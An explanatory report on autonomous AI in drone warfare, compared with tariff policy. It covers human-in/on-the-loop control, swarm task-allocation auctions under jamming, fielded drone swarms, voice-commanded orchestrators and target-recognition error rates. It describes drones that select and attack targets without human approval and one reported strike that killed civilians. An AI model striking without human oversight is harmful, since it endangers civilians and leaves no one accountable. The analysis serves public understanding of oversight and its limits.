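# Autonomous AI in Drone Operations and Trade Policy: Fast Decisions and the Replacement of Committees

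## What is being delegated, and why speed matters

Autonomous AI systems carry out part or all of a decision without waiting for a person at each stage. Armed forces use them in drones, which increasingly have to fly where an opponent jams the radio and fakes satellite navigation signals. In trade policy, the pressure to act quickly comes from tariffs, the taxes that governments charge on imported goods. A government can announce a tariff overnight, and other governments, customs offices and financial traders then have to respond. Armed forces are now using drones with some autonomy in combat in Ukraine. Nobody has confirmed a case of a government letting an AI system set a tariff rate, though software handles much of the tariff-related work in customs offices and financial markets.

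### Two decisions, four steps

Suppose six drones are on their way to bomb a supply depot. Halfway there, they lose the radio link to their pilots in a contested drone corridor, a strip of airspace that drones must cross while an opponent jams, deceives or shoots at them. Four tasks now have to be done, with or without a person. The first is to gather information on each drone's position, how many are still flying and what the cameras show. The second is to interpret that information, because the shape below could be the depot, a decoy or a school. The third is to decide whether to go on, circle, turn back or attack something else, and the fourth is to carry out that decision.

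Trade policy involves the same steps. Suppose a trade ministry learns that its country's biggest export market will put a 25% tariff on its cars from the first of next month. Officials have to find out what the tariff covers and work out which firms it will hurt and by how much. Ministers then choose whether to retaliate, negotiate or do nothing. If they retaliate, officials have to publish a legal notice and change the rates in the customs computers.

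Researchers who study how people work with machines have long used this four-way split. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, named the steps information acquisition, information analysis, decision and action selection, and action implementation. In their model, a designer can set each step independently, anywhere from fully manual to fully automatic.

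A machine can take over any one step without the others. Software that collects foreign tariff notices and sends them to an official automates only the gathering. Software that labels a vehicle in a drone's video as a tank does some of the interpreting, but the pilot still decides. A legislature can automate only the deciding, without AI, by passing a law that raises a duty once imports exceed a certain volume; people still count the imports and collect the duty. A drone that flies itself the last few hundred metres to a target its pilot has picked automates only the action.

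The phrase "the AI decides" is usually too vague to be useful. The most important question is who holds the decision right, meaning the authority to choose an action, as distinct from the work of preparing it or carrying it out. A minister who signs a list of tariffs that a program drew up overnight still holds the decision right, even if she changed nothing on the list, though she may not have really exercised it. The program is a decision-support system, which is software that gathers information and proposes or ranks actions for a person to decide on. An integrated system is one connected system that gathers data, assesses it, proposes or chooses an action, and passes it on for execution.

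The older way of making such decisions is the committee, a group whose members must consult, vote or consent before a decision takes effect. The US Department of Defense uses one to review autonomous weapons. Under its *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), also known as Directive 3000.09, three senior officials must approve certain new autonomous weapons before formal development begins, and three must approve them again before the military fields them. A working group from ten offices, including lawyers and testers, supports the officials. The review covers types of weapons, not individual strikes.

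### In, on and out of the loop

The usual scale of human involvement has three levels. With a human in the loop, the system cannot act until a person approves each action. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With the human out of the loop, no one can approve or stop individual actions once the system is activated.

The Pentagon's categories are slightly different. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. An operator-supervised autonomous weapon selects its own targets, but an operator can step in and end the engagement. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, a 2026 analysis from an online journal of law and security policy, roughly matches semi-autonomous weapons to "in the loop" and operator-supervised ones to "on the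 loop". The match is inexact because a homing missile that finds its way to the target after launch can count as semi-autonomous, since the operator chose the target beforehand.

A system's place on the scale can also change during a fight. The US Navy's Phalanx, a rapid-fire gun that protects ships from missiles and aircraft, normally works under direct human control. When more threats arrive than a person can track, the operator switches it to an automatic mode. A drone's place on the scale can change without anyone on its own side choosing it. A supervisor on the loop needs a working radio link, so an opponent who jams the link pushes the supervisor out of the loop without changing the drone's software. The Department of Defense requires a weapon that cannot finish an engagement within the intended time and area to either break it off or get more input from its operator, so a drone that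 has lost its link must break off the engagement.

Some specialists would drop the "loop" vocabulary. Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, points out that the American directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which a commander can exercise before launch. It does not require a human in the loop, although officials often say it does. Horowitz has a stake in this reading, since his Pentagon office rewrote the directive in 2023, but the text supports him. He objects that "loop" suggests constant supervision, which even ordinary guided missiles do not get. The terms are still useful for describing who can stop what, and when, as long as readers don't take them as statements of the law.

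### Why "autonomous weapon" has no settled meaning

The main written definitions of an autonomous weapon nearly agree. The Pentagon defines it as a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) uses almost the same words. Human Rights Watch (2023) noticed that the Pentagon had dropped "human" from the older phrase "human operator", but the meaning changed little because the directive's glossary defines an operator as a person.

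Under the American directive, an operator may "select" a specific group of targets, such as one formation of enemy tanks, but a whole class, such as every tank of a certain model, is too broad. Just Security gives the example of a brigade that sends a swarm (a group of drones that divide tasks among themselves) against a tank formation that scouts spotted twenty minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. If the drones then hunt them down one by one, the directive does not settle whether an operator selected those targets, and it is unclear who would answer for an unlawful strike. The ICRC sees the central problem with such weapons as the user's inability to know in advance who or what will be hit, because the weapons strike when sensor readings fit a general target profile.

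People also disagree about whether to judge a weapon by what it can do or by how its owners use it. The American firm Anduril markets its Altius drones as able to run a whole mission with an operator on the loop, but its chief executive said in a 2023 interview that an operator still makes the final decision on each target. The Altius is therefore plausibly autonomous in capability but semi-autonomous in practice, though both descriptions rely on the company's own claims. If capability is the test, autonomous weapons have existed since at least the early 1990s, when Israel's Harpy drone was finding and attacking radar transmitters by itself.

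A newer dispute is over what counts as the weapon. *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, argues that the definition should include the command software that picks targets and assigns drones to them, because the choice to strike is increasingly made there. This is consistent with the Pentagon's own test, which is based on selecting and engaging targets and doesn't mention hardware. It would also bring a lot of software now treated as office software under weapons rules. The White House ordered an update of the directive in June 2026, and CSIS wrote the paper with that update in mind.

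Experts can label the same drone differently. Ukrainian intelligence described Russia's V2U as autonomous, and Just Security relays reports that it can find, select and attack targets without an operator. CSIS also calls the V2U "fully autonomous" but maintains that nobody has yet fielded a drone with true end-to-end autonomy, and those two claims are hard to reconcile. The safest reading is that the V2U comes closer to full autonomy than its rivals, and that outsiders cannot verify how close.

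States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2013 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 member states. A week of talks in Geneva ended in November 2026 without an agreement to start negotiating binding rules, and the discussions will continue until 2028. Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, attributes the block to Russia. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) also names the United States, and Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, relaying Reuters, adds Israel. The convention works by consensus, so one state can block a decision. Just Security attributes much of the earlier lack of progress to disagreement over definitions. That is probably part of the reason, but clearer definitions would not persuade a state that does not want to be bound.

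### How the two settings differ

The most obvious difference is time. The drone group has seconds or minutes before it flies into something, runs low on battery or misses its target, while the ministry has until the first of next month. The ministry may feel rushed, and a minister may want an answer for the evening news, but the deadline is political and the government could let it pass. Traders who hold shares in the carmakers have less time, since prices can move within seconds of the announcement.

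Both settings involve an opponent who adapts. In the drone corridor, the opponent does so constantly and deliberately. The Department of Defense lists jamming, false signals and decoys among the causes of weapon failure, and wants systems tested against adversaries who change their methods. Tariffs also provoke adaptation, but more slowly. The other government retaliates, and importers reroute goods through third countries or find a lower-tariff customs category for them. In either case, software trained on past behaviour may make wrong predictions once that behaviour changes.

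The harm from a mistake is harder to compare. A drone that mistakes a school for a depot kills people within moments and in one place. A badly chosen tariff raises prices and eliminates jobs. That harm is spread thinly across many people but could be very large in total, and it may take months to show that the tariff caused it.

A strike also cannot be undone, although the drone can turn around until the last few seconds. A government can lift a tariff and even refund the money, but it can't restore lost contracts or bankrupt suppliers, and the other side may keep its retaliation in place. Lack of time gives the drone group the best excuse for skipping human approval, but its wrong decisions are also the hardest to reverse. The ministry usually has time to think, so the same excuse should persuade people much less there.

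### The arguments for delegation, and the worry

The deadline argument is that some decisions have to be made before a human can make them. Phalanx is the standard example. Horowitz reports that the US Navy has deployed it since 1980, and that it has recently protected ships in the Red Sea from Houthi missiles. The Pentagon accepts this argument in its policy, which exempts operator-supervised weapons from the extra senior review if they target equipment and defend bases or crewed ships against sudden or massed attacks. A jammed drone is the extreme case, because its operator cannot send it a decision.

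However, arguments from urgency tend to spread to slower decisions. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes a September 2026 memorandum in which Pentagon head Pete Hegseth told commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using counter-drone equipment. Anyone who turns down a request must sign an explanation. Although the memorandum is about approving equipment and delegates no firing decisions to machines, it illustrates how an institution under time pressure shifts the burden of justification onto whoever wants to refuse.

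A shortage of people is another reason to delegate. According to CSIS, a typical Ukrainian or Russian strike with one small drone on one target takes three to six people, including a pilot, someone watching the sensors, a payload engineer and a commander. At that rate, a thousand simultaneous strikes would take 3,000 to 6,000 people. This is roughly an upper estimate because crews could share some roles, but Ukraine uses hundreds of thousands of drones a month, so the demand for people is clearly still large. A tariff office has a milder version of the problem, with a small staff handling thousands of product codes.

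*Operationalising human control*, an article on the military affairs website Grounded Curiosity, argues that armed forces may need to design and use autonomous weapons at human speed rather than let the machine's pace set the deadline. That demand is reasonable when one side controls the tempo, but much harder to meet when missiles are already on their way to the ship.

The main worry is that automation could remove the people who question decisions. A drone strike crew is slow and expensive, but it includes several people who might point out a mistake, such as a wrong target. The same is true of the economists and lawyers who read a draft tariff before the minister signs it. If one integrated system does all of their work, the commander or minister may keep the authority to decide but lose everyone who used to question the decision. Parasuraman and colleagues gave a related warning that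 automation changes what people do as well as replacing them, and can give the remaining operator new coordination work.

Defenders of delegation reply that the questioning still happens, but earlier, when officials review the weapon and a commander authorises the mission. Horowitz essentially takes this position. Grounded Curiosity denies that earlier human input can substitute for control during use. The disagreement depends on how much can change between approval and action. Very little may change for a ship's gun firing at incoming missiles, but in the case of the scattered tanks, nearly everything changed within twenty minutes.

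The table below places four systems on the scale. The customs and trading rows describe common arrangements, which vary between countries and firms.

| System | What the software does | Where the person stands | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| V2U, a Russian attack drone | Reportedly finds, selects and attacks targets without a radio link | Out of the loop | Ukrainian intelligence, relayed by Just Security; degree of autonomy uncertain |
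| Maven Smart System, US command software | Combines intelligence and supports targeting | In the loop: people take the strike decision | Use documented by CSIS |
| Customs risk-scoring software | Flags incoming shipments for inspection | In the loop: an officer decides whether to open the container | General practice |
| News-reading trading program | Places orders seconds or less after a headline | On the loop for the program as a whole, out of the loop for each order | General practice |

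## How a group of drones divides its work when radio links fail

The six drones heading for the supply depot have lost the radio link to their pilots, but they may still be able to reach one another. Drones use a separate link to communicate with each other, and interference has a harder time blocking it because a neighbour is only a few hundred metres away. How much of the mission they can still complete depends on which links are down and where the software that divides the work is running. Roboticists call this division of work "task allocation".

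### Three ways to organise a group

Under central control, one computer, usually on the ground, collects every drone's position and sends each drone its task. It has information about the whole group, so it can search for the best division of the work. The drawback, as Lott and Honary (2026) point out in *Decentralized Multi-Robot Task Allocation Under Degraded Communication*, is that communication, computing and authority are all in one place. If an opponent jams the ground link, each drone has only the last task it received, and if one crashes, the computer can't reassign its task to another.

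In a leader-follower group, one drone, rather than a computer on the ground, runs the planning software and sends the others their tasks. The group can keep working without a link to the ground as long as the followers receive the leader's signal. If the leader crashes, the followers can only follow the last orders they received.

The US military flew a group like this in January 2026, in the first experiment of its Swarm Forge programme. Breaking Defense's *DIU offers $100M in prizes for voice-controlled AI-enabled drone swarm ‘orchestrator’* describes one "brain" drone leading three expendable ones, which struck three simulated tanks within seconds. The narrator of the Pentagon's video said the leader would identify what to hit. Auterion, which supplied the software, told Breaking Defense that a human operator had designated the targets and left the details to the AI. If Auterion is right,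 the leader only divided up targets a person had already chosen.

For its next test, planned for June, the Pentagon wanted decentralised control so that losing one drone would not stop the rest, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon preparing for drone swarm ‘crucible’*. Companies had to fly at least four drones at once, with software from more than one vendor. In its invitation, the Pentagon also admitted that the United States has neither enough drones nor the doctrine to use them in mass.

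In a decentralised, or leaderless, group, every drone runs the same allocation software and exchanges messages with whichever neighbours it can reach, so no single crash stops the others. But drones with different information can arrive at different answers, so that two of them take the same task or none of them takes it. Under jamming, a leaderless group keeps making new plans, some of which will be wrong, whereas a centrally controlled group cannot update its plan.

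### An auction with no auctioneer

*Consensus-Based Decentralized Auctions for Robust Task Allocation* (Choi, Brunet and How, 2009) presents one of the standard leaderless methods, the consensus-based bundle algorithm. It works like an auction in which the bidders themselves keep track of the bids.

Each drone calculates how well placed it is for every task and bids on the one that suits it best. It then sends its neighbours a list of the best bid it has received so far for each task and the drone that made it. When a neighbour's list contains a better bid, the drone copies that bid into its own list, and if the bid beats its own claim, it gives up the task. A fixed rule ensures that drones always break ties the same way. The drones repeat these steps until the lists stop changing.

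Suppose drones A, B and C have to search three areas, and each has enough battery for only one. The drones bid for each area with their flying times in minutes, and the lowest bid wins.

| | Area 1 | Area 2 | Area 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone A | 2 | 5 | 9 |
| Drone B | 3 | 4 | 8 |
| Drone C | 6 | 5 | 7 |

In the opening round, each drone bids on its nearest area. A bids 2 minutes on area 1, B bids 3 on area 1, and C bids 5 on area 2. When they exchange lists, A's 2 beats B's 3, so B bids on its next choice, area 2, where its 4 beats C's 5. C can't beat A's bid on area 1, so it takes area 3, which no drone has claimed, with a bid of 7. Another exchange changes nothing, and the auction ends.

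Drone A searches area 1, B searches area 2 and C searches area 3, for a total of 13 minutes' flying. This is the shortest total among the six possible ways to divide the areas, and the next shortest is 15 minutes.

The auction doesn't always do this well. If drone D can reach area 1 in 2 minutes and area 2 in 3, while drone E needs 3 and 9, D wins area 1 by one minute. That leaves E with a 9-minute flight and brings the total flight time to 11 minutes. Swapping the areas would reduce it to 6. Choi and colleagues proved that, under reasonable assumptions about the scoring, their algorithm ends with a conflict-free division of at least a certain quality, but they did not claim that it finds the best one.

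The "bundle" in the name refers to the several tasks a drone can take on. Each drone builds a route by adding one task at a time wherever it adds the least flying, and it bids that added amount. If the drone then loses a task mid-route, it must also release every task after it. For example, area 3 may have added little flying only because the drone was going to start from area 2. One late message can therefore undo half a route and make several drones bid again.

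The original algorithm works in rounds, but real radios rarely deliver every drone's messages at the same moment. *Asynchronous Decentralized Task Allocation for Dynamic Environments* (Johnson, Ponda and colleagues, 2011) further develops a version in which drones send and process bids whenever they can.

### What happens when one drone drops out

Now suppose C's radio fails before the bidding starts. A and B hold the same auction as before and take areas 1 and 2. C has no bids except its own, so it flies to its nearest area, area 2. All three drones have followed the rules, but B reaches area 2 after four minutes, C reaches it after five, and no drone searches area 3.

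The effect of a radio failure depends on when it happens. To choose the right area, C needs to know only that another drone can reach area 1 sooner and that B can reach area 2 sooner. If C's radio fails permanently after it has learned both facts, it still flies to area 3. If it has learned only the fact about area 2, it flies to area 1 and duplicates A's work.

If the radio loses half of all messages at random and each of those two facts goes out once, both get through one time in four. Sending each fact three times raises that to about 77%. But jamming tends to block everything for a while rather than block messages at random, and then all three attempts fail together.

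Lott and Honary simulated the problem on a larger scale, with four robots sharing ten targets on a grid. They counted a division as stable if every target had exactly one robot and the plan then stayed the same through a series of checks. With perfect links, the asynchronous bundle algorithm produced a stable division in 98 of 100 attempts. When half of the messages were lost, it did so in only 9. In another 26 attempts, it found a complete division at some point but did not keep it.

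Two of the other methods scored 100 out of 100 even with half the messages lost. In one, each robot predicts what its teammates will choose and uses messages to correct the prediction. In the other, called DMCHBA, each robot solves the whole group's problem by itself and sends no bids. The drones in the example could do the same if each had all nine flying times in memory. C could then work out that it belongs in area 3 without receiving any messages.

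Those perfect scores are less impressive than they look because the simulation gave every robot the starting positions and all the targets, and kept the robots still while they planned. Drones that have spent ten minutes in a contested corridor will have drifted, turned back or crashed. If B is no longer where C's software places it, C's calculation may be wrong, and C cannot detect the error. When Lott and Honary let the robots move, DMCHBA also produced wasted trips. With degraded links, about 1.7 trips per mission went to a target that a teammate had already visited.

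The overall delay was still fairly small. With 40% of messages lost, DMCHBA's longest route grew by about 13%, from 22.1 steps to 24.9. This suggests that a leaderless group can tolerate quite a lot of confusion if it keeps replanning. However, each simulated mission continued until the robots had visited every target, so any gap in the search could only show up as a delay. The simulation also exempted collision warnings from message loss, which a real jammer would not do.

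Planning everything in advance can also be slow. With fifty targets and perfect links, the asynchronous bundle algorithm used a median of 310 seconds of computing time on a laptop before take-off. When the robots bid on a couple of targets at a time during the mission, it used about a quarter of a second in total. A group with a deadline therefore has a good reason to divide the work as it goes.

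Liu and Zhang (2026), in *CC-OPI*, take this approach in a simulated search and rescue mission where tasks have deadlines, so a missed task counts as a failure. The drones' radios reach only 250 metres, and the group keeps splitting into disconnected subgroups. Liu and Zhang note that the bundle algorithm's guarantees depend on messages eventually reaching every drone. The links don't all have to work at once, but they must connect the whole group over some limited period, which they often fail to do in this simulation.

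The remedy is to make each drone prefer tasks near its own region. In the three-drone example, suppose C's home is area 3 and its software adds a three-minute penalty for going anywhere else. C's totals for areas 1, 2 and 3 become 9, 8 and 7 minutes, so it flies to area 3 without any contact. A region could go unattended if its own drone crashes, so the method drops the penalty for urgent tasks that no drone has taken.

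With these changes, the simulated drones completed about 80% of their tasks, about seven percentage points more than with the bundle algorithm adapted to run in flight and roughly 20 points more than with a single round of bidding before departure. But they also sent more messages and did some redundant flying. Neither simulation includes an opponent who chooses when to jam, so both probably overstate how well their methods would work.

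### Telling a swarm from a crowd

News reports use the word "swarm" loosely, even for drones that don't divide tasks among themselves. Kryzhanivska (2026) observes in *Drone warfare in Ukraine* that the word often describes Russia's mass attacks on Ukraine. Hundreds of drones flying preset routes are hard to stop, but if one crashes, the others carry on as before.

The number of drones in an attack doesn't alone show whether they operated as a swarm. The Straits Times' *Autonomous swarms are the future of drone warfare*, an article from the Economist, cites Russian military commentators who described Ukrainian strikes with 300 to 400 drones on a narrow front in March 2026. The article adds that swarms "may have played a role", but several hundred pilots flying one drone each could also have carried out such strikes.

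Some weapons follow a fixed order to avoid choosing the same target. When a crew fires several of Britain's Brimstone anti-tank missiles, which have been in service for over 20 years, one attacks the highest-priority target, another the next highest, and so on. Russia's V2U drones use wing colours to keep a similar order. This method leaves no bids to jam, but it works poorly when something unexpected happens.

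A useful test is to remove one drone mid-flight and see whether another changes its task because the drones communicate. Auterion's boss says its Nemyx software passes because another drone automatically takes over the lost one's target. Serhii Kupriienko, chief executive of the Ukrainian software company Swarmer, sets a stricter standard in Kryzhanivska's report. Every drone must have information about all the others and be able to make decisions without a leader. The drones in the Florida test would not meet this standard because they had a brain drone.

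### What armed forces have flown

Swarmer has the strongest public record in combat. The Decoder's *Ukraine now uses AI-controlled drone swarms against Russian targets in military operations*, based on a Wall Street Journal report, describes a typical mission with three drones. A scout maps a route to a Russian position, and two bombers follow. The operator chooses the area and authorises an attack once there is a target. The drones then decide which bomber will strike and when.

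Ukrainian sources report more than a hundred missions, usually with three to eight drones, and Swarmer has tested groups of up to 25. The crew for a strike fell from nine people to three: a planner, a navigator and a pilot. This saving is believable, because CSIS estimates that a single-drone strike takes three to six people, so three drones flown separately would need nine to eighteen.

The company's own figures are far larger. Kupriienko says a swarm can include up to 690 drones. razomua.media's *Swarmer heads to Nasdaq* reports that Swarmer's share prospectus mentions data from more than 100,000 combat missions. Both mission counts could be right if the larger one includes every flight that used Swarmer's software, even by drones flying alone. The larger count would then be weak evidence of how often drones have divided work among themselves. Swarmer was also selling shares at the time,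 and large numbers can help attract investors.

Kupriienko also says, more modestly, that cooperative autonomy is not yet widespread, and that Swarmer has spent recent months getting groups of ten or more small drones ready for operational use, a much smaller scale than 690. The Straits Times cites Ukrainian analysts who think mature swarms of tens of drones are still two or three years away, largely because it is hard to build bigger mesh networks, in which drones share data with one another directly. *Event-Triggered Adaptive Consensus for Multi-Robot Task Allocation* (2026) identifies the same problem in the bundle algorithm, where the messages needed to settle conflicts can clog a large group's radio links. One remedy is to split the swarm into local clusters that hold smaller auctions.

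Kupriienko also says that a human can step in when a single drone goes wrong, but that with a swarm "intervention becomes impossible". An operator might still be able to call off the whole group if the radio works, but correcting one drone's choice among dozens would be harder. If the link is down, the only controls left are any limits on area and time that someone set before launch.

Sine Engineering, a company in Lviv, supplies a simpler system called Pasika, or "apiary". Its drones find their own way to a preset area and circle there, in radio contact with one another, until the operator sends them to attack targets he has identified. An operator in Ukraine's National Guard told the Straits Times' source that Pasika has been highly effective against massed Russian assaults, which might have moved too fast for individual drones to stop. This is only one soldier's account, but it is plausible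 because the drones are already overhead when the assault begins.

Pasika's software handles the journey and the waiting, but a human operator makes the most important decision in task allocation, which targets to attack. This makes the last radio link essential, because a drone that loses contact while circling has no task.

The American company Shield AI has tested its Hivemind software on a group of different types of drones. MilitaryLeak's *Shield AI-Destinus Campaign Achieves Milestone in Collaborative Drone Flight* (2026) reports that a V-BAT, a drone that takes off vertically, flew in Oklahoma with Hornets, drones made by the European firm Destinus. The V-BAT relayed radio signals between the ground and the Hornets. RBC-Ukraine's *ИИ впервые управлял боевыми дронами в системе роя* adds that, according to the developers, Hivemind started with a general mission plan, then changed routes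 and reassigned targets without human intervention as it received new information in flight.

The mix of aircraft is the most interesting part of the test, because a swarm that only works with identical drones would be of limited use to armed forces. Defence Blog's *Shield AI tests autonomous swarm teaming in Oklahoma* explains that they own drones from many manufacturers, with different radios and software. The relay can get a message around a jammed link, but it also gives the opponent one especially valuable aircraft to shoot at. Shield AI (2026) has since reported a further test in Spain, which used the Hornet as an interceptor against other drones. These are all company demonstrations, so they are weaker evidence than Swarmer's combat missions.

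Britain's trials have been slower and more methodical. Mediafax, a Romanian news agency summarising a British government release, reports that eight drones operated as a group in an eight-week experiment. The army and its research laboratory compared a system from BlueBear, which belongs to Saab, with one from a consortium led by Applied Intuition. Janes dates an eight-vehicle test with Applied Intuition's pilots to 28 April 2026. Forces News quotes the armed forces minister, Al Carns, as saying the first phase ended that month and the resulting test system is now in the field for experiments. More trials are due in 2026 and 2027.

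British, American and Australian soldiers then tested swarms together on Salisbury Plain in June, launching up to six drones at a time. The Australian Department of Defence's *AUKUS partners test drone swarm tactics* (2026) quotes a drone operator who called the software "pretty simple". The drones flew to a location, divided the sector into parts, scanned them and sent back images, much as in the three-area example. According to the British Army's *Strength in swarms*, the main achievement was a system that let the three countries' swarms share data. Any auction between the swarms would depend on such a system, because software built for bids in metres can't compare them with bids in minutes.

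Public accounts of the British trials give the number of drones and the length of the experiments, but these figures reveal little about what happens when a drone loses contact. Mediafax reports that in September Lockheed Martin tested a group of defensive drones that formed a moving barrier against an attacking swarm. According to Lockheed, the formation kept working when some drones temporarily lost their connection. To judge this result, readers would need to know how many drones dropped out and for how long, since a barrier with one brief gap is much easier to maintain than one with half its drones out of contact.

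### Giving the group an order in plain English

A leaderless swarm still needs a person to give it orders. The Pentagon wants one person to be able to command a mixed fleet of aircraft, boats and ground vehicles by speaking or typing, through software called the Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator. On 13 January, the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the US military, launched a contest to develop the software, with up to $100 million in prizes (DIU, 2026). Companies go through a series of increasingly difficult "sprints", and those that can't complete one are eliminated.

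The Decoder's *Musk's companies join Pentagon competition for voice-controlled autonomous drone swarms* describes a six-month contest in five phases, the later ones including target acquisition and engagement. On 19 November 2026 the Pentagon said the programme was moving ahead and that it would publish the results after the competition ended, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW’s Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Moves Ahead*. *Pentagon Announces Development of Software to Control Drone Swarms* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, quotes the same announcement and also gives no results. The contest took its last entries in January and should have finished in the summer, so it seems to be running late.

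The orchestrator has to transcribe an order if it is spoken, interpret it, plan what each vehicle will do and send the plan to the vehicles. Errors can occur at each stage.

One of the Pentagon's sample orders, quoted by Breaking Defense, is "place crafts 1-5 in echelon left", which means in a diagonal line. "One to five" sounds just like "one, two, five" when spoken, so the software could move three boats instead of five. Battlefield noise will cause many errors that are harder to foresee.

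Another sample order tells the vehicles to hold position, save their batteries and wait "unless a threat crosses Line Bravo". The software could get every word right and still misinterpret the order. A fishing boat might or might not count as a threat. The order also leaves out what the vehicles should do if a threat crosses the line, and attacking, retreating and calling for help are all reasonable guesses.

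Planning also adds ambiguities. If an officer tells three drones to watch a bridge, the orchestrator could send all three to the bridge or put two of them on the roads leading to it. The officer may not have thought about which she wanted.

Suppose the officer changes her mind and sends the group to a different bridge, but a radio link fails and the new order reaches only two of the three drones. The group is now following two different orders, and she would not see this on a screen that shows only the latest one. The contest rules require the orchestrator to work with intermittent links and to show operators realistically which communications are available, "preventing false assumptions of control".

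Pilots read important instructions back to air traffic controllers, and an orchestrator could similarly show its plan on a map before sending it. That would reveal the missing boats but help less with the fishing boat, because the officer and the software can apply the word "threat" to different things.

Several defence officials told Bloomberg, as relayed by the Decoder, that they want to limit generative AI to translating commands and keep it from controlling the drones. OpenAI, which is taking part through Applied Intuition, is contributing only functions like voice control, while SpaceX and xAI are reportedly working on the entire project. The separation between translation and control is sensible but hard to maintain. To translate "unless a threat crosses Line Bravo" into something a drone can execute, the software has to define "threat", and that definition determines when the drones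 stop waiting.

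## How a drone recognises a target and who permits the strike

A drone that has to wait "unless a threat crosses Line Bravo" needs a way to tell a threat from a fishing boat. Attack drones usually do this with image recognition. Engineers train a program on thousands of labelled pictures until it associates patterns of pixels with labels such as "tank" or "truck". In flight, the program draws a box around each object in the video and gives the object a label and a score. If the score passes a threshold the engineers chose, the program treats the object as a target.

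Once the software has drawn a box around a target, one model of drone shows the box to a pilot and waits for approval, while another dives at the target without waiting. News reports tend to call both autonomous.

### Four abilities behind one word

The least controversial ability is flying without satellite navigation, because it involves no target and a drone that delivers batteries could use it too. The drone stores pictures of the terrain and compares them with the view from its camera to work out where it is. McAuliffe writes in *Lethal algorithms* that both Russia and Ukraine fly drones that use AI to navigate.

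Many drones can also steer themselves towards a target that the pilot has selected on the screen, even if jamming cuts the radio link. Soldiers call this last-mile autonomy, and Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine* describes it as routine on both sides. Every mass-produced version of Russia's Molniya, a cheap foam-and-plywood drone, has basic AI guidance, according to CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*. Russia reportedly launched about 2,200 Molniya-2s in September 2025. Their standard software tracks a moving shape that stands out from the background but doesn't recognise vehicles, so it would follow an ambulance as readily as a tank.

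When software proposes a target, it marks objects in a video and a person decides what to do about them. *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (Institute for the Study of War, 2025) describes how Ukraine's Vezha system does this with video streams from the front. The Russian manufacturer ZALA has similar software on its reconnaissance drones, whose crews pass targets to separate attack drones. Both armies therefore use such software in normal operations, but it mostly does not run on the drone that carries the explosives.

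Only the last ability lets a drone choose a target and attack it without a person. Russia has used it in combat, probably in the V2U and more recently in some Molniyas. Ukraine says it has tested this ability in Crimea. Neither side appears to use it routinely.

Official announcements can blur the distinction between these abilities. In June 2026, Ukraine's then defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, said a new interceptor automated 95% of the work of shooting down a Shahed, a long-range attack drone. Censor.NET's *Ukrainian interceptor drones are already autonomously shooting down Shaheds* reports both this figure and his description of the process. He said an operator picks the target and orders the strike, then the software flies the interceptor and locks on. The decision to strike is therefore part of the 5% that is not automated.

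Ukraine's defence ministry said in September 2026 that successful strikes with AI guidance had risen tenfold since the start of the year. The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, claims that its target-lock module, which starts at $150, multiplies hit rates by two to five. The ministry and the company both have reasons to report good news, but the low price makes rapid growth believable. McAuliffe points out that there are no reliable counts and that these systems are probably still a small percentage of the millions of drones the two sides have used, which is compatible with a tenfold rise from a small number.

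### How a good classifier can be wrong most of the time

Suppose a drone's camera passes over 1,000 objects, and 10 of them are real targets, such as armoured vehicles. The other 990 are cars, tractors, sheds and wrecks. The software flags 95% of the real targets and 2% of everything else. On average, it will flag 9.5 real targets and 19.8 other objects, so only about 32% of the objects it flags are real targets.

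When there are 99 other objects for every target, even a small error rate produces many false alarms. The share of alarms that are correct therefore depends heavily on how common targets are, even if the software stays the same.

| Real targets among 1,000 objects | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 475 | 10 | 98% |
| 100 | 95 | 18 | 84% |
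| 10 | 9.5 | 19.8 | 32% |
| 1 | 0.95 | 20 | 5% |

When a developer tests the software on equal numbers of tanks and other objects, 98% of its alarms are correct. It might do nearly as well over a column of armoured vehicles, but over a town with one military truck, 19 out of 20 alarms would be false.

If the software detected all ten targets, the share of correct alarms would rise only from 32% to 34%. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 2% to 0.2% would raise that share to 83%.

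A person who checks the alarms can achieve the same improvement. If she rejects nine out of ten false alarms and approves all the real targets, 83% of the strikes she approves will be against real targets. If she approves every alarm, the figure falls back to 32%, the same as for a drone that attacks the first object it flags with nobody checking.

### Why the front is harder than the test range

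Decoys make these figures worse because soldiers build them to look like targets. If 20 of the 990 other objects are decoys and the software flags half of them, the share of correct alarms falls from 32% to 24%.

Defenders can also disguise the real target. In Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine, they have propped plastic sheeting at odd angles around propane tanks to confuse image recognition, according to the Tom's Hardware article *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*.

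Fog, snow and dusk reduce the contrast that the software relies on. If it finds only 60% of real targets in bad weather and its false-alarm rate doesn't change, 23% of its alarms will be correct. Distance has a similar effect because a faraway vehicle covers only a few pixels. In May 2025, a Ukrainian manufacturer quoted by the Institute for the Study of War said that the cameras on small piloted drones could not recognise targets at 500 metres, and that the drones struggled to follow moving ones. In September 2026, Ukraine's defence ministry tested whether drones could lock on to a moving armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away and hit it without the pilot touching the controls, so it probably no longer thought the task was impossible.

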